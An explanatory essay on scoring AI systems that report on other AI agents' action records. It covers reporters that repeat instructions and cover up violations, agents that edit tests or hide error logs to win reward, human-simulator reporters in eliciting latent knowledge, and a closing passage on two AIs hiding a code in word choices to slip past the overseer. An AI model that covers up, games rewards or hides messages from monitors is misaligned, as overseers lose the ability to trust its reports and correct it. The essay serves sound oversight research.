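# Rewarding AI systems that report on other AI systems, and how their reports become empty

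## An AI that reports on another AI, and who rewards it

An AI agent carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The people who set the task rarely read every step, so some organisations now have a second AI system read the log and write a short report for a human. Developers train AI systems on scores, so someone has to decide how to score these reports. A poor choice can produce reports that read well but contain no information about what the agent did.

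The arrangement has three roles. The *actor* is the AI system that receives instructions and acts on them. The *reporter* is the AI system that tells the overseer what the actor did. The *overseer* is a human, or a process standing in for one, who reads the reports and gives the rewards. The *action record* is the log of what the actor did, including its commands, edits and messages.

| Role | Sees | Does | Reward depends on |
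|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The instructions and the files or systems it works on | Carries out the task and leaves an action record | The overseer's judgement of the work |
| Reporter | The instructions and the action record | Writes a report | Whatever the overseer decides to pay for |
| Overseer | The instructions, the report and at most a small part of the action record | Reads reports and sets both rewards | Nothing; it is the source of the rewards |

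Suppose a company's billing program fails a test because it computes an invoice total of 10.74 when the expected total is 10.75. A developer tells a coding agent to fix the failing test without editing the test file. The agent can make the test pass by correcting a rounding mistake in the program or by changing the expected total in the test file to 10.74. The agent's action record runs to several hundred commands and edits, and the developer will not read it, so a second AI, the reporter, reads it and writes a summary. In an accurate summary, the reporter tells the developer whether the agent fixed the rounding and left the test file alone, or broke the instruction by changing the expected total.

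A one-line comparison of the test file before and after would settle the matter, and any sensible team would run one. The example is useful because the right answer is so plain. Most instructions that matter in practice, such as "don't weaken the security checks" or "stay within what the customer asked for", can't be checked this way, so the overseer depends on somebody's reading of the record.

### Why people use reporters

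The usual reason for having AI report on other AI is volume. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that agents act faster, for longer and in greater quantity than people can realistically review. Its main example is an investigation of agents that OpenAI was testing, which attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200 over one week. According to Cadena 3, Greenblatt told reporters that there was too much data to understand events without relying on AI.

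Routine use began before that incident. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for abuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. One step condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), into a summary of a few hundred. A further step combines the summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report on the overall pattern, with citations so that a human reviewer can open the original interactions. Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough, counting "mostly" accurate as sufficient.

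Those numbers are good, but they are limited for our purpose in two ways. First, the team was looking mainly for users who misuse the system, where the actor may be doing exactly what the user told it to do. That is a different target from an actor that departs from its instructions. Second, the team steered its summariser with prompts, so the ratings apply to a capable model that was asked for a fair summary. A model trained for a long time with a reward for its summaries could behave quite differently.

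By 2026, AI companies were using AI systems to report on their own coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI based on public disclosures. At OpenAI, a frontier reasoning model reviews internal coding sessions, and its review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, automated layers do most of the reading, and humans read roughly thirty summaries a week. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) adds detail from later disclosures. OpenAI's system includes a model that reads an agent's conversation and written reasoning, and an agent that reconstructs what happened in suspicious cases. Anthropic's monitors review transcripts afterward and are weaker than the models they monitor.

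Monitoring is less complete than the companies' figures suggest. OpenAI said it monitored around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood found about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and an AI monitor can't report on traffic it never receives. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients to argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractically expensive, with the data scattered among firms that do not share it. They also cite Anthropic's finding that one kind of real-time AI check can raise the cost of running a model by more than 20%.

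Some records are also too technical for the person who has to act on them. A compliance officer at that bank may have the authority to stop an agent but be unable to follow its database queries. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Docent, a tool that the research group Transluce built for a related problem. Docent takes a large set of agent transcripts and a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and turns the description into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains that behaviour. Human experts can then criticise the procedure without reading the transcripts.

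According to Cadena 3, the technology blogger Simon Willison warned that a malicious agent may try to fool another AI if it suspects that AI is watching. That is a real danger, but a report can be empty even when the actor hides nothing and the reporter has read every line.

### Reward, strategy and equilibrium

In training, a *reward* is a number that developers assign to a model's output. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely and outputs like the poorly rewarded ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the model's habits reflect what earned reward, which may not be what the developers intended.

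Saying that a reward gives the reporter an "incentive" to write a certain kind of report means here only that training under this reward makes such reports more likely. The model need not know about the reward, want it or reason about how to get it. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the now standard method of training models on human ratings, claims in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training methods produce models that do want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If he is right, the problem of empty reports gets worse. But the problem doesn't depend on his claim, because training makes a habit that earns more reward more common whether or not anything in the model is aiming for that reward.

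A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what a participant does for everything it might see. The reporter sees the instructions and the action record, so its strategy specifies a report for every possible combination of instructions and record. One strategy is to read the record and describe it accurately. Another is to ignore the record and restate the instructions in the past tense ("The agent fixed the failing test without editing the test file"). A reporter whose output depends on the instructions but not on the action record is a *repeating reporter*.

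An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who switches sides alone does worse, even though the whole country could switch together and be no worse off. Developers usually adjust one model at a time in response to what the others are doing. At an equilibrium, no such change earns more reward, so the reward gives no incentive to move to other strategies. This is true even if the equilibrium is very bad for the overseer.

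### Informed oversight

The difficulty of rewarding an AI system for work one cannot fully see has a history of its own, under the name *informed oversight*. Christiano posed the problem, and jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, wrote the short formal statement that follows. An overseer B watches an actor A. The actor produces some output *y*, whose true value to the overseer is U(*y*), and the overseer pays a reward B(*y*). The overseer would like the actor to do its best at making U large. If B(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of U(*y*) relative to the actor, paying B(*y*) achieves this. Efficient here means that the actor cannot foresee in which direction the estimate will be wrong, so that by the actor's own lights

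E[U(*y*) − B(*y*)] = 0 for every *y* it might produce.

The output with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected value. If the actor knows something that would change the overseer's estimate, the equation fails, and training can favour outputs that the overseer overrates.

jessicat gives an example from cryptography in which an overseer cannot reward the actor properly, however much cleverer than the actor it is. The example uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is a standard one. Suppose the overseer values strings *y* that equal O(111*x*), the result of putting 111 in front of some string *x* and applying the function. The actor can make such a string quickly. If *x* is 100 bits long, at most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible strings are valuable,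 so a string drawn at random has a chance of at most 1 in 2^156 of being valuable. Yet the valuable strings look just like random ones. An overseer who sees only *y* cannot tell them apart, so it gives the same average reward for both, and the actor has no incentive to produce the valuable kind.

This version is easy to fix, because the actor can hand over *x* and the overseer can apply the function and compare. The reverse case, where the overseer values strings that do *not* come from O(111*x*) for any short *x*, is harder. An actor that draws its string at random has done the right thing but has no proof of it, while an actor that started from some *x* can simply not reveal it. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same text, explains that a good output in the easy version comes with a short proof that it is good, while the only short proofs in the hard version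 are proofs that something is bad.

Reports on instructions mostly resemble the hard version. If the coding agent edited the test file, a reporter can point to the line in the action record where it did so, and the developer can check that in seconds. If the agent did not, the developer can confirm this only by checking the whole record. The overseer is still much better off than in the cryptographic case, because nobody can feasibly recover *x* from *y*, whereas the developer could read the entire record in an afternoon. Where the record is complete and a human can follow it, the overseer can therefore check it now and then. Where a human can't follow the record, the case is closer to the cryptographic one. Anthropic uses monitors weaker than the models they watch, so the reporter too may fail to grasp what the actor knew about its own action. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which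 studies how to get a model to state what it knows, grew out of this gap.

An obvious alternative is to have the actor explain itself, as coding agents already do. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers read the agent's write-up alongside its code and tend to go along with the stated intent. Training the actor to explain itself better runs into a conflict of interest. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of having the agent produce an action together with an explanation. Its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The conflict arises when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the developer would rate the passing test at 10, but only at 2 after learning that the agent changed the expected total, and a full explanation adds 3. The agent then gets 2 + 3 = 5 if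 it explains fully and 10 if it stays silent. Raising the reward for information creates another problem. As the comment on Arbital points out, an agent that is rewarded for information and also picks the action will pick actions for the information they offer.

In principle, a separate reporter avoids both problems, because it did not choose the action and the overseer does not have to reward it based on how good the action looks. What the overseer should reward it for instead is still an open question.

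### The agreement reward

The developer in the example has two documents at hand, the instructions and the report. The reward that takes the least work to compute, here called the *agreement reward*, compares them and gives full reward when the report matches the instructions. It is a simplified example meant to make the fault easy to see, not an account of how any of the companies above train their monitors. The agreement reward is appealing because a program can compute it for every report without anyone opening an action record, and because accurate reports usually get full reward as long as the actor usually follows its instructions.

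But the comparison doesn't use the action record. A repeating reporter earns the full amount every time, even when the agent changed the expected total in the test file, and no other strategy can earn more. The overseer gains nothing by paying attention to reports that never vary. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. This is a *degenerate reporting equilibrium*, in which the reports read the same whatever the actor did and the overseer learns nothing from them. Game theorists who study messages that are free to send call a similar case a babbling equilibrium.

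Such reports can be true, which makes the problem hard to notice. If the agent leaves the test file alone in 95 episodes out of 100, a reporter that always says so is right 95 times out of 100. But reading its report should not change the developer's estimate, which stays at 95%, because the reporter would have written the same sentence in the other five episodes. An accurate reporter would have identified those five, but its agreement reward would have been lower for each one.

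## Why a reward for agreement with instructions produces repetition

Under the agreement reward, a reporter loses reward by telling the truth when the actor doesn't follow its instructions. Let *q* be the probability that the actor follows them in an episode. The reporter earns 1 for sending "complied", which matches the instructions, and 0 for sending "did not comply". A reporter that always sends "complied" earns 1 per report, while a truthful reporter earns *q* on average. If a coding agent told to leave the test file alone does so in 95 episodes out of 100, the truthful reporter averages 0.95, which is 0.05 less per report than the repeating reporter.

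Partial honesty fares no better. Suppose the reporter sends "complied" with probability *a* after a compliant episode and with probability *b* after a violation. Its expected reward is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Truthful reporting means *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. But the reward rises with *b* whenever *q* is below 1, so each violation the reporter covers up increases its average reward.

The overseer's loss can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before the developer reads the report, their uncertainty about compliance is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), or about 0.29 bits at *q* = 0.95. A truthful report removes all of this uncertainty, while a report that repeats the instruction removes none. Even a loss of 0.29 bits can matter in practice. Suppose the developer loses ten hours by accepting a change that breaks the instruction, and one hour by sending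 it back. Without information, the developer accepts everything and loses half an hour per episode on average. With truthful reports, the developer sends back only the changes that break the instruction, which reduces the average loss to three minutes.

A more sophisticated comparison between the report and the instructions does not solve the problem. If the overseer computes the reward from those two texts alone, a given report earns the same reward whatever the action record contains. So for given instructions, the reporter can earn at least as much by always submitting one particular report as by varying its report with the record. This is still true if the overseer replaces the matching program with a language model that grades reports for detail and plausibility. The highest-scoring report may then be long and convincing, but the reporter can still write it without reading the record.

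### Rewarding the actor through the same report

Suppose the overseer also gives the actor a reward of 1 when the report is "complied" and 0 when it isn't. Following the instructions lowers the actor's reward by 0.2, because correcting the rounding takes more steps than changing the test file and the developers penalize steps.

If an actor that tries to comply always succeeds, "comply and report truthfully" is an equilibrium. The actor earns 0.8 and would earn 0 by editing the test file, since the reporter would reveal the edit. The reporter earns 1, the maximum. But it would also earn 1 by repeating the instructions, so the reward gives it no reason to report truthfully instead. The table shows what happens when an actor that tries to comply fails 5% of the time.

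| | Reporter tells the truth | Reporter repeats the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Actor tries to comply | Actor 0.75, reporter 0.95 | Actor 0.80, reporter 1 |
| Actor edits the test file | Actor 0, reporter 0 | Actor 1, reporter 1 |

Repetition now earns the reporter strictly more in both rows, as it would with any nonzero chance of a slip. Once the reporter repeats, the actor earns 1 by editing the test file and 0.80 by trying to comply. The only equilibrium left is the bottom right cell, where the actor always breaks the instruction and both systems earn full reward.

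The move toward that cell can look harmless for a long time. While the reporter covers up fewer than about 79% of violations, the actor does better by complying, so the developer sees good work and a slowly rising reward. Past that point, the actor does better by editing the test file. Every episode is then a violation, and the reporter gains twenty times as much from covering up as it did when 5% of episodes were violations.

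Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give a more general account of how a reporter's fault spreads to the actor. In their model, a human wants an action to equal some unknown quantity θ. A strong actor prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and a weak monitor, which knows *b* but not θ, prefers θ + *w*. If the monitor may set any reward for the actor, it chooses one that leads the actor to θ + *w*. The monitor's bias then fully replaces the actor's, and the human bears a loss of *w*². Bergemann and colleagues also show that the human can avoid this loss, even without knowing *w*, by restricting the rewards from which the monitor may choose. Their construction depends on the model's simple payoffs and assumes that the monitor cares about the actor's action, whereas a reporter rewarded for agreement has no stake in that action.

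### Cheap talk

Economists have studied uninformative messages since at least 1982, when *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. This setting is now called *cheap talk*, meaning that messages affect payoffs only through what the receiver does. Such a game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT course).

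Cheap talk can also be informative if the two sides want similar things. Let the state θ be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, such as the share of a customer's requirements that the actor met. The overseer wants to estimate θ correctly, and the reporter wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact reporting isn't an equilibrium, because the reporter would inflate its reports if the overseer believed them. But the reporter can still credibly report whether θ is below or above 0.3. The overseer then estimates θ as the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the reporter wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. If the reporter wants the estimate to be too high by 0.25 or more, no such boundary exists and only babbling is possible. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium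 in their model divides the range into intervals like this. They also proved that, under further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium becomes more useful to the receiver as the two sides' preferences get closer.

The overseer rewards the message itself, so the agreement reward isn't cheap talk. This puts the overseer in a worse position than in a cheap-talk game, where an informative equilibrium may exist alongside a babbling one and the parties might manage to move to the informative one. Under the agreement reward with *q* below 1, no truthful equilibrium exists, however carefully the overseer reads.

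Rewarding or penalising a reporter for what its message says can also help the overseer. Wolitzky describes models in which the sender bears a "lying cost" that grows as the message moves away from the truth. The agreement reward has the same form, but the penalty grows as the report moves away from the instructions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. A reporter that must quote lines from the action record, which a program then looks up, is close to this second kind of sender.

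### When training finds the strategies

Equilibrium analysis shows where training can settle, but not whether it will get there. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the sender in Sobel and Crawford's game with a learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a table of how much reward each message has earned in each state and sends the messages with higher rewards more often. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. When both sides want the same thing, learning leads away from babbling even if the sender starts there. In the baseline case, any strategy that learning settles on achieves at least 98% of the benefit of full disclosure. When the sender is biased, learning never settles, but in simulations both sides do better with the shifting language than in the best equilibrium.

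That is encouraging about babbling, but it doesn't carry over to the agreement reward. The reward for Calvano and colleagues' sender depends on the receiver's decision, so the sender earns more by sending informative messages, which lead to better decisions. Under the agreement reward, the same process of reinforcing whatever earns more reward leads to repetition.

Language models learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in the direction that raises the expected reward. Take the simplest case, in which a single adjustable number *z* fixes the probability *b* of covering up a violation, through *b* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to *z* is then

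(1 − *q*) *b* (1 − *b*).

This slope is never negative, so training never favours a return to honesty. But it is very small when *b* is small. With *q* = 0.95, the slope is about 0.00005 for a reporter that covers up one violation in a thousand, against 0.0125 for one that covers up half of them. A model that starts out honest may therefore barely change in a short period of training, while the same reward may make it dishonest in a longer one, so good reports early in training are weak evidence that the reward is sound.

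Developers train an actor by sampling its outputs at random so that it tries different things, and some of those samples will break the instructions. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium if the actor never breaks the instructions, but that case rarely occurs during training.

### Conditions that favour repetition

Few overseers would reward agreement alone. Many rewards combine it with something else, such as a human's opinion of the report or a bonus when a mistake is found. Six conditions make such a combined reward more likely to produce repetition anyway.

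- The reporter sees the instructions. It needs a text to repeat. If ten instructions were equally likely and the reporter saw only the actions, a guess would match one time in ten, and reading the actions would pay much better.

- The overseer does not see the actions. Two episodes with the same instructions and the same report then earn the same reward, even if the actor complied in one and not in the other. Audits weaken this condition.

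- Violations are rare. This one is less simple than it looks. Under the pure agreement reward, rarity makes honesty cheaper, because the truthful reporter loses only 1 − *q*. The trouble comes when the overseer pays for accuracy instead. Truth then earns 1 and repetition earns *q*, so with one violation in a thousand episodes honesty is worth only 0.001 per report, and several hundred episodes in a row may contain no violation from which the reporter could learn.

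- The overseer penalises false alarms. Say that one episode in twenty is a violation, and the reporter finds a sign that is ten times as likely after a violation as after compliance. The chance of a violation is then about 34%. If a false alarm and a missed violation cost the same, "complied" is still the better report, and the sign would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change that. If a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, the figure is 57. Human reviewers dislike false alarms for good reasons, but a reporter limited to two answers will leave out a good deal of real suspicion. One that could report "34%" would pass it on.

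- Reading the record is costly. Developers may charge a model for the length of its reasoning or limit how much it can read. If reading costs *k*, a truthful reporter on the agreement reward earns *q* − *k*, so repetition wins even when the actor never slips. With a reward for accuracy, repetition wins once *k* exceeds 1 − *q*, and at one violation in a thousand almost any charge is enough. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied the corresponding change to Sobel and Crawford's model, in which the sender must first acquire its information, usually at a cost.

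- Actor and reporter share a reward. If both earn more when the overseer approves the work, the reporter wants approval whatever the actor did. Wolitzky gives a sender that always wants the same decision from the receiver as an example of a game in which every equilibrium is uninformative. Rewarding the two systems for agreeing with each other has a similar weakness. Bergemann and colleagues point out that agents penalised for disagreement might simply choose the same fixed action.

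These conditions reinforce each other because the last gives the reporter a reason to cover up and the second makes covering up safe. An overseer who can change only one should probably change the second, because rewarding accuracy requires finding out, at least sometimes, what the actor did.

### When the human sees only part of what happened

An overseer who relies on a reporter can end up judging work from an incomplete view, but this more commonly happens without a reporter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person rates what a model shows them, and developers train the model on these ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF favours when the person sees only part of what happened.

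They write *J* for the average true value of what a model does, and *J*_obs for the average value that the human believes it to have after seeing the observations. RLHF increases *J*_obs. In any one episode the human may overestimate the true value or underestimate it. Write *E*⁺ for the average overestimate and *E*⁻ for the average underestimate, each counted as zero in episodes where the human errs in the other direction. It follows that

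*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing the model that RLHF produces with the best possible model. In *deceptive inflation*, the human overestimates the RLHF model's work more (*E*⁺ is higher), and the work looks better (*J*_obs is higher). In *overjustification*, the human underestimates the work less (*E*⁻ is lower), but the work is worse (*J* is lower).

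Their main theorem covers cases where each course of events always produces the same observations. If the model RLHF selects is not truly the best, and RLHF would not select the best model, then the selected model must show at least one of the two faults. This follows from the equation, because the selected model has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the best model. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be higher, which requires a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both.

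Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The human sees only a log. The agent can add a short piece of code to its command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A human who sees no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the human values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, and suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.1. The silent log then gets −0.6 on average, much better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours hiding. With these values, the human would have to suspect hiding more than five times out of six before training favoured showing the error. Lang and colleagues simulated such installations and found that the agent's behaviour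 switched where their theory predicted.

In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, one of the paper's co-authors, Emmons, gives the example of a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents see it while they try to watch television, is overjustification. Emmons adds that neither definition refers to what goes on inside the agent, so a habit learned by trial and error counts as deceptive inflation if it meets the two conditions.

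When an overseer relies on a reporter, the report is the overseer's observation. An overseer who believes "complied" overestimates the work in every episode with a violation, so repetition produces a large *E*⁺. An overseer who knows that the reporter always repeats the instructions isn't deceived, but learns nothing from the report.

Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct the ratings by modelling what the human believed. If the human praised a silent log in the belief that the agent had merely skipped the installation, the praise should count in favour of skipping. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it three times. The corrected version failed in the fourth test because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the learner can infer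 only the average value of the two cases from the ratings.

Lang and Forré (2025) developed the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. People don't hold beliefs about every state of a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The example comes from an early experiment in which people gave good ratings to a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball. If developers know that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can apply the good ratings to grasping. Nobody can write down a person's features exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from a large language model, but their work is theoretical and does not test this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating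 Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not transfer to open-ended work by agents.

A model of the overseer's beliefs can help developers interpret a rating. But if the reporter repeats "complied" for different episodes, the model can't show how those episodes differed, because the reports don't contain that information.

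### Judging agreement against the record

There is a good case for rewarding reports that agree with the action record. In a scheme built by Li and colleagues, a monitor reads the full record of an agent's work and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A separate verifier, which also has the record, scores the monitor. A correct accusation earns +*c*, a correct report of no deception earns 0, and anything else, including a missed deception, earns −*c*.

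With *c* = 1 and deception in 5% of episodes, a truthful monitor earns 0.05 on average, one that always reports "no deception" earns −0.05, and one that always accuses earns at most −0.90. This reward favors truthful reporting, yet it differs from the agreement reward only in which document the verifier compares the report against.

The verifier can be somewhat inaccurate. Suppose its average score for any report can be wrong by up to *ε*. A correct report of no deception might then score as low as −*ε*, and an incorrect report as high as −*c* + *ε*, so the correct one still scores higher if *ε* is less than *c*/2. Li and colleagues prove that if this condition holds and the agent's penalty for proven deception is large enough, every equilibrium of their game has a truthful monitor and an honest agent.

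They tested the scheme with small language models. In one task, agents answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. Agents trained only for success used the source almost every time, while agents trained under the scheme almost never did. In a role-playing task, where another AI judged whether the agent was deceptive, the largest agent's rate of deception was 31% with ordinary training and 7% with the scheme.

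The full verifier first checks, by simple text matching, that the passages the monitor quotes occur in the record. Without this step, the verifier accepted about half of the claims it should have rejected, the measured *ε* rose to roughly *c*, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source almost every time. This result fits the theory well, but it comes from small models in tasks where the designers knew which tool was off limits.

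The quoted passages mostly help the verifier check accusations. It can penalise a missed violation only if it finds the violation itself. An eight-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, was good enough as the verifier for question answering and simulated shopping. For a coding session of several hundred commands, a verifier that could find missed violations would be repeating the reporter's work, and the developer would need a reason to trust it more than the reporter.

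## Choosing the examples and inputs a reporter learns from

A developer who can't verify every report could read some of the records in full, label each of those episodes "complied" or "did not comply", and train the reporter to reproduce the labels. This rewards accuracy on the labelled episodes instead of agreement with the instructions. But even if every label is correct, more than one strategy may reproduce them all, and training then rewards the truthful strategy no more than the others.

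In the simplest case, the actor complied in every labelled episode. A reporter that always sends "complied" then gets every label right, and so does a truthful one. Such sets of labels are common when violations are rare. If one episode in a thousand contains a violation, a random sample of 500 episodes will contain none about 61% of the time.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how such one-sided sets affect methods for telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Most of the methods had no labels, which is harder than the developer's situation. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.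 One method instead learned from labelled statements comparing numbers, a much easier subject. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

If the developer adds enough violations to the labelled set, the repeating reporter gets them wrong and training moves away from it. But the developer can only label violations they recognise, so training can still produce a different kind of bad reporter.

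### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes this second problem with an example in which an AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves while a human watches through a camera. The system includes a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's view and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to the human.

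Some plans look good because the diamond stays safe, and others because somebody has swapped it for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly after such tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal calculations, although the video doesn't show it. This is its latent knowledge. The developers therefore attach a *reporter* to those calculations and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can label the answers only for scenarios simple enough for a human to follow, and they hope the reporter will also answer correctly in the others.

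Christiano and his co-authors model both the human's and the predictor's understanding as networks of linked variables. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at every point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts the result into the human's terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a human would conclude from only the video and the planned actions.

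The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on every scenario that the human can judge correctly, so the labels can't separate them. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. For example, if the human mislabels 2 scenarios in 100 because they always overlook one kind of trick, the simulator matches all 100 labels and the direct translator matches only 98.

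A reporter that reads an action record can go wrong in the same way, by predicting what the overseer would conclude from it. Three episodes of the coding example show that this differs from repeating the instructions. In the third, the agent changes a template and then runs a script that rebuilds the test file from it. The developer doesn't know that the script does this, so they would see nothing wrong in the record.

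| What the agent did | Repeating reporter | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the rounding | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| Changed the expected total in the test file | Complied | Did not comply | Did not comply |
| Changed the template and ran the script | Complied | Complied | Did not comply |

The human simulator's reports, unlike the repeating reporter's, contain real information, but only what the overseer would have noticed by reading the records carefully. That may be enough for an overseer who understands the records but has too many to read. It helps little when the overseer can't follow the records, because the simulator reproduces the same blind spots.

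In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that can send its operator every reading from its laser scanner, though the operator still can't tell from the raw points what shape the obstacles have. They also turned the argument about labels into two theorems. They call a reporter an *evaluation simulator* if it gives whatever answer the evaluator believes, whether or not the evaluator is human.

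In the first theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. Every reporter that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is then an evaluation simulator. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure does not favor any one of the reporters that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator.

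The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the simulator is possible but not how likely it is, and real training procedures produce some equally accurate models more often than others. The theorem also does not rule out methods that inspect the reporter's internal workings as well as its answers. It shows that correct labels alone cannot guarantee honesty, which is why most proposed remedies try to add something else to training that favors the direct translator.

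### Penalising slow or complex reporters

Christiano and his co-authors test a remedy by looking for one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. A counterexample therefore shows that the remedy isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some remedy would survive every such case.

One family of remedies adds a penalty to training, so that the procedure minimises

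error on the labels + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator make the same errors on correct labels, so the penalty decides between them.

A penalty on complexity favours a human simulator over a translator once the predictor's terms are far enough from human ones. The penalty looks promising because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human reasons, while a translator needs only the conversions from the predictor's terms to the human's. But the simulator's size depends only on the human's model, so it stays fixed, while the translator has to get larger if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and larger again if it represents the room as atoms or fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

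Penalising computation time has a similar rationale. The simulator has to reason through the human's model for every question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the human's reasoning on the training questions is easy to reproduce, the time needed to simulate it is again fixed, while looking things up in an enormous predictor may be slow. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive, and leave open the possibility that someone could assemble training questions hard enough to make simulation slower than translation.

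They also consider penalizing the reporter for how far into the predictor's calculation it looks. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so a translator could stop earlier. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for looking further can answer "safe" at that point.

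Reading action records already puts a reporter at a disadvantage, as discussed earlier, and these penalties add to it. They can therefore favour the repeating reporter, which is simpler and faster than the other two. This risk shrinks as violations become more common in the labelled set, because repetition then produces more errors. A developer who wants to use such a penalty should therefore put many violations into the training set first.

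### Making the report useful to another AI

After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new remedies and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening in the vault. When a rigged camera makes the video of a stolen diamond identical to the video of a safe one, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter can also vary its answers by randomly picking any story consistent with the video.

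A more careful version rewards only useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter gets more reward when the second AI does well, so random answers get none.

This fails if the two systems develop a hidden code. A report on the coding agent might contain 20 places where either of two words would do, such as "changed" or "modified". Those choices alone can encode more than a million different messages (2^20), and the developer would read every version as "The agent fixed the failing test without editing the test file". The second AI could get everything it needs from the word choices even if that statement is false.

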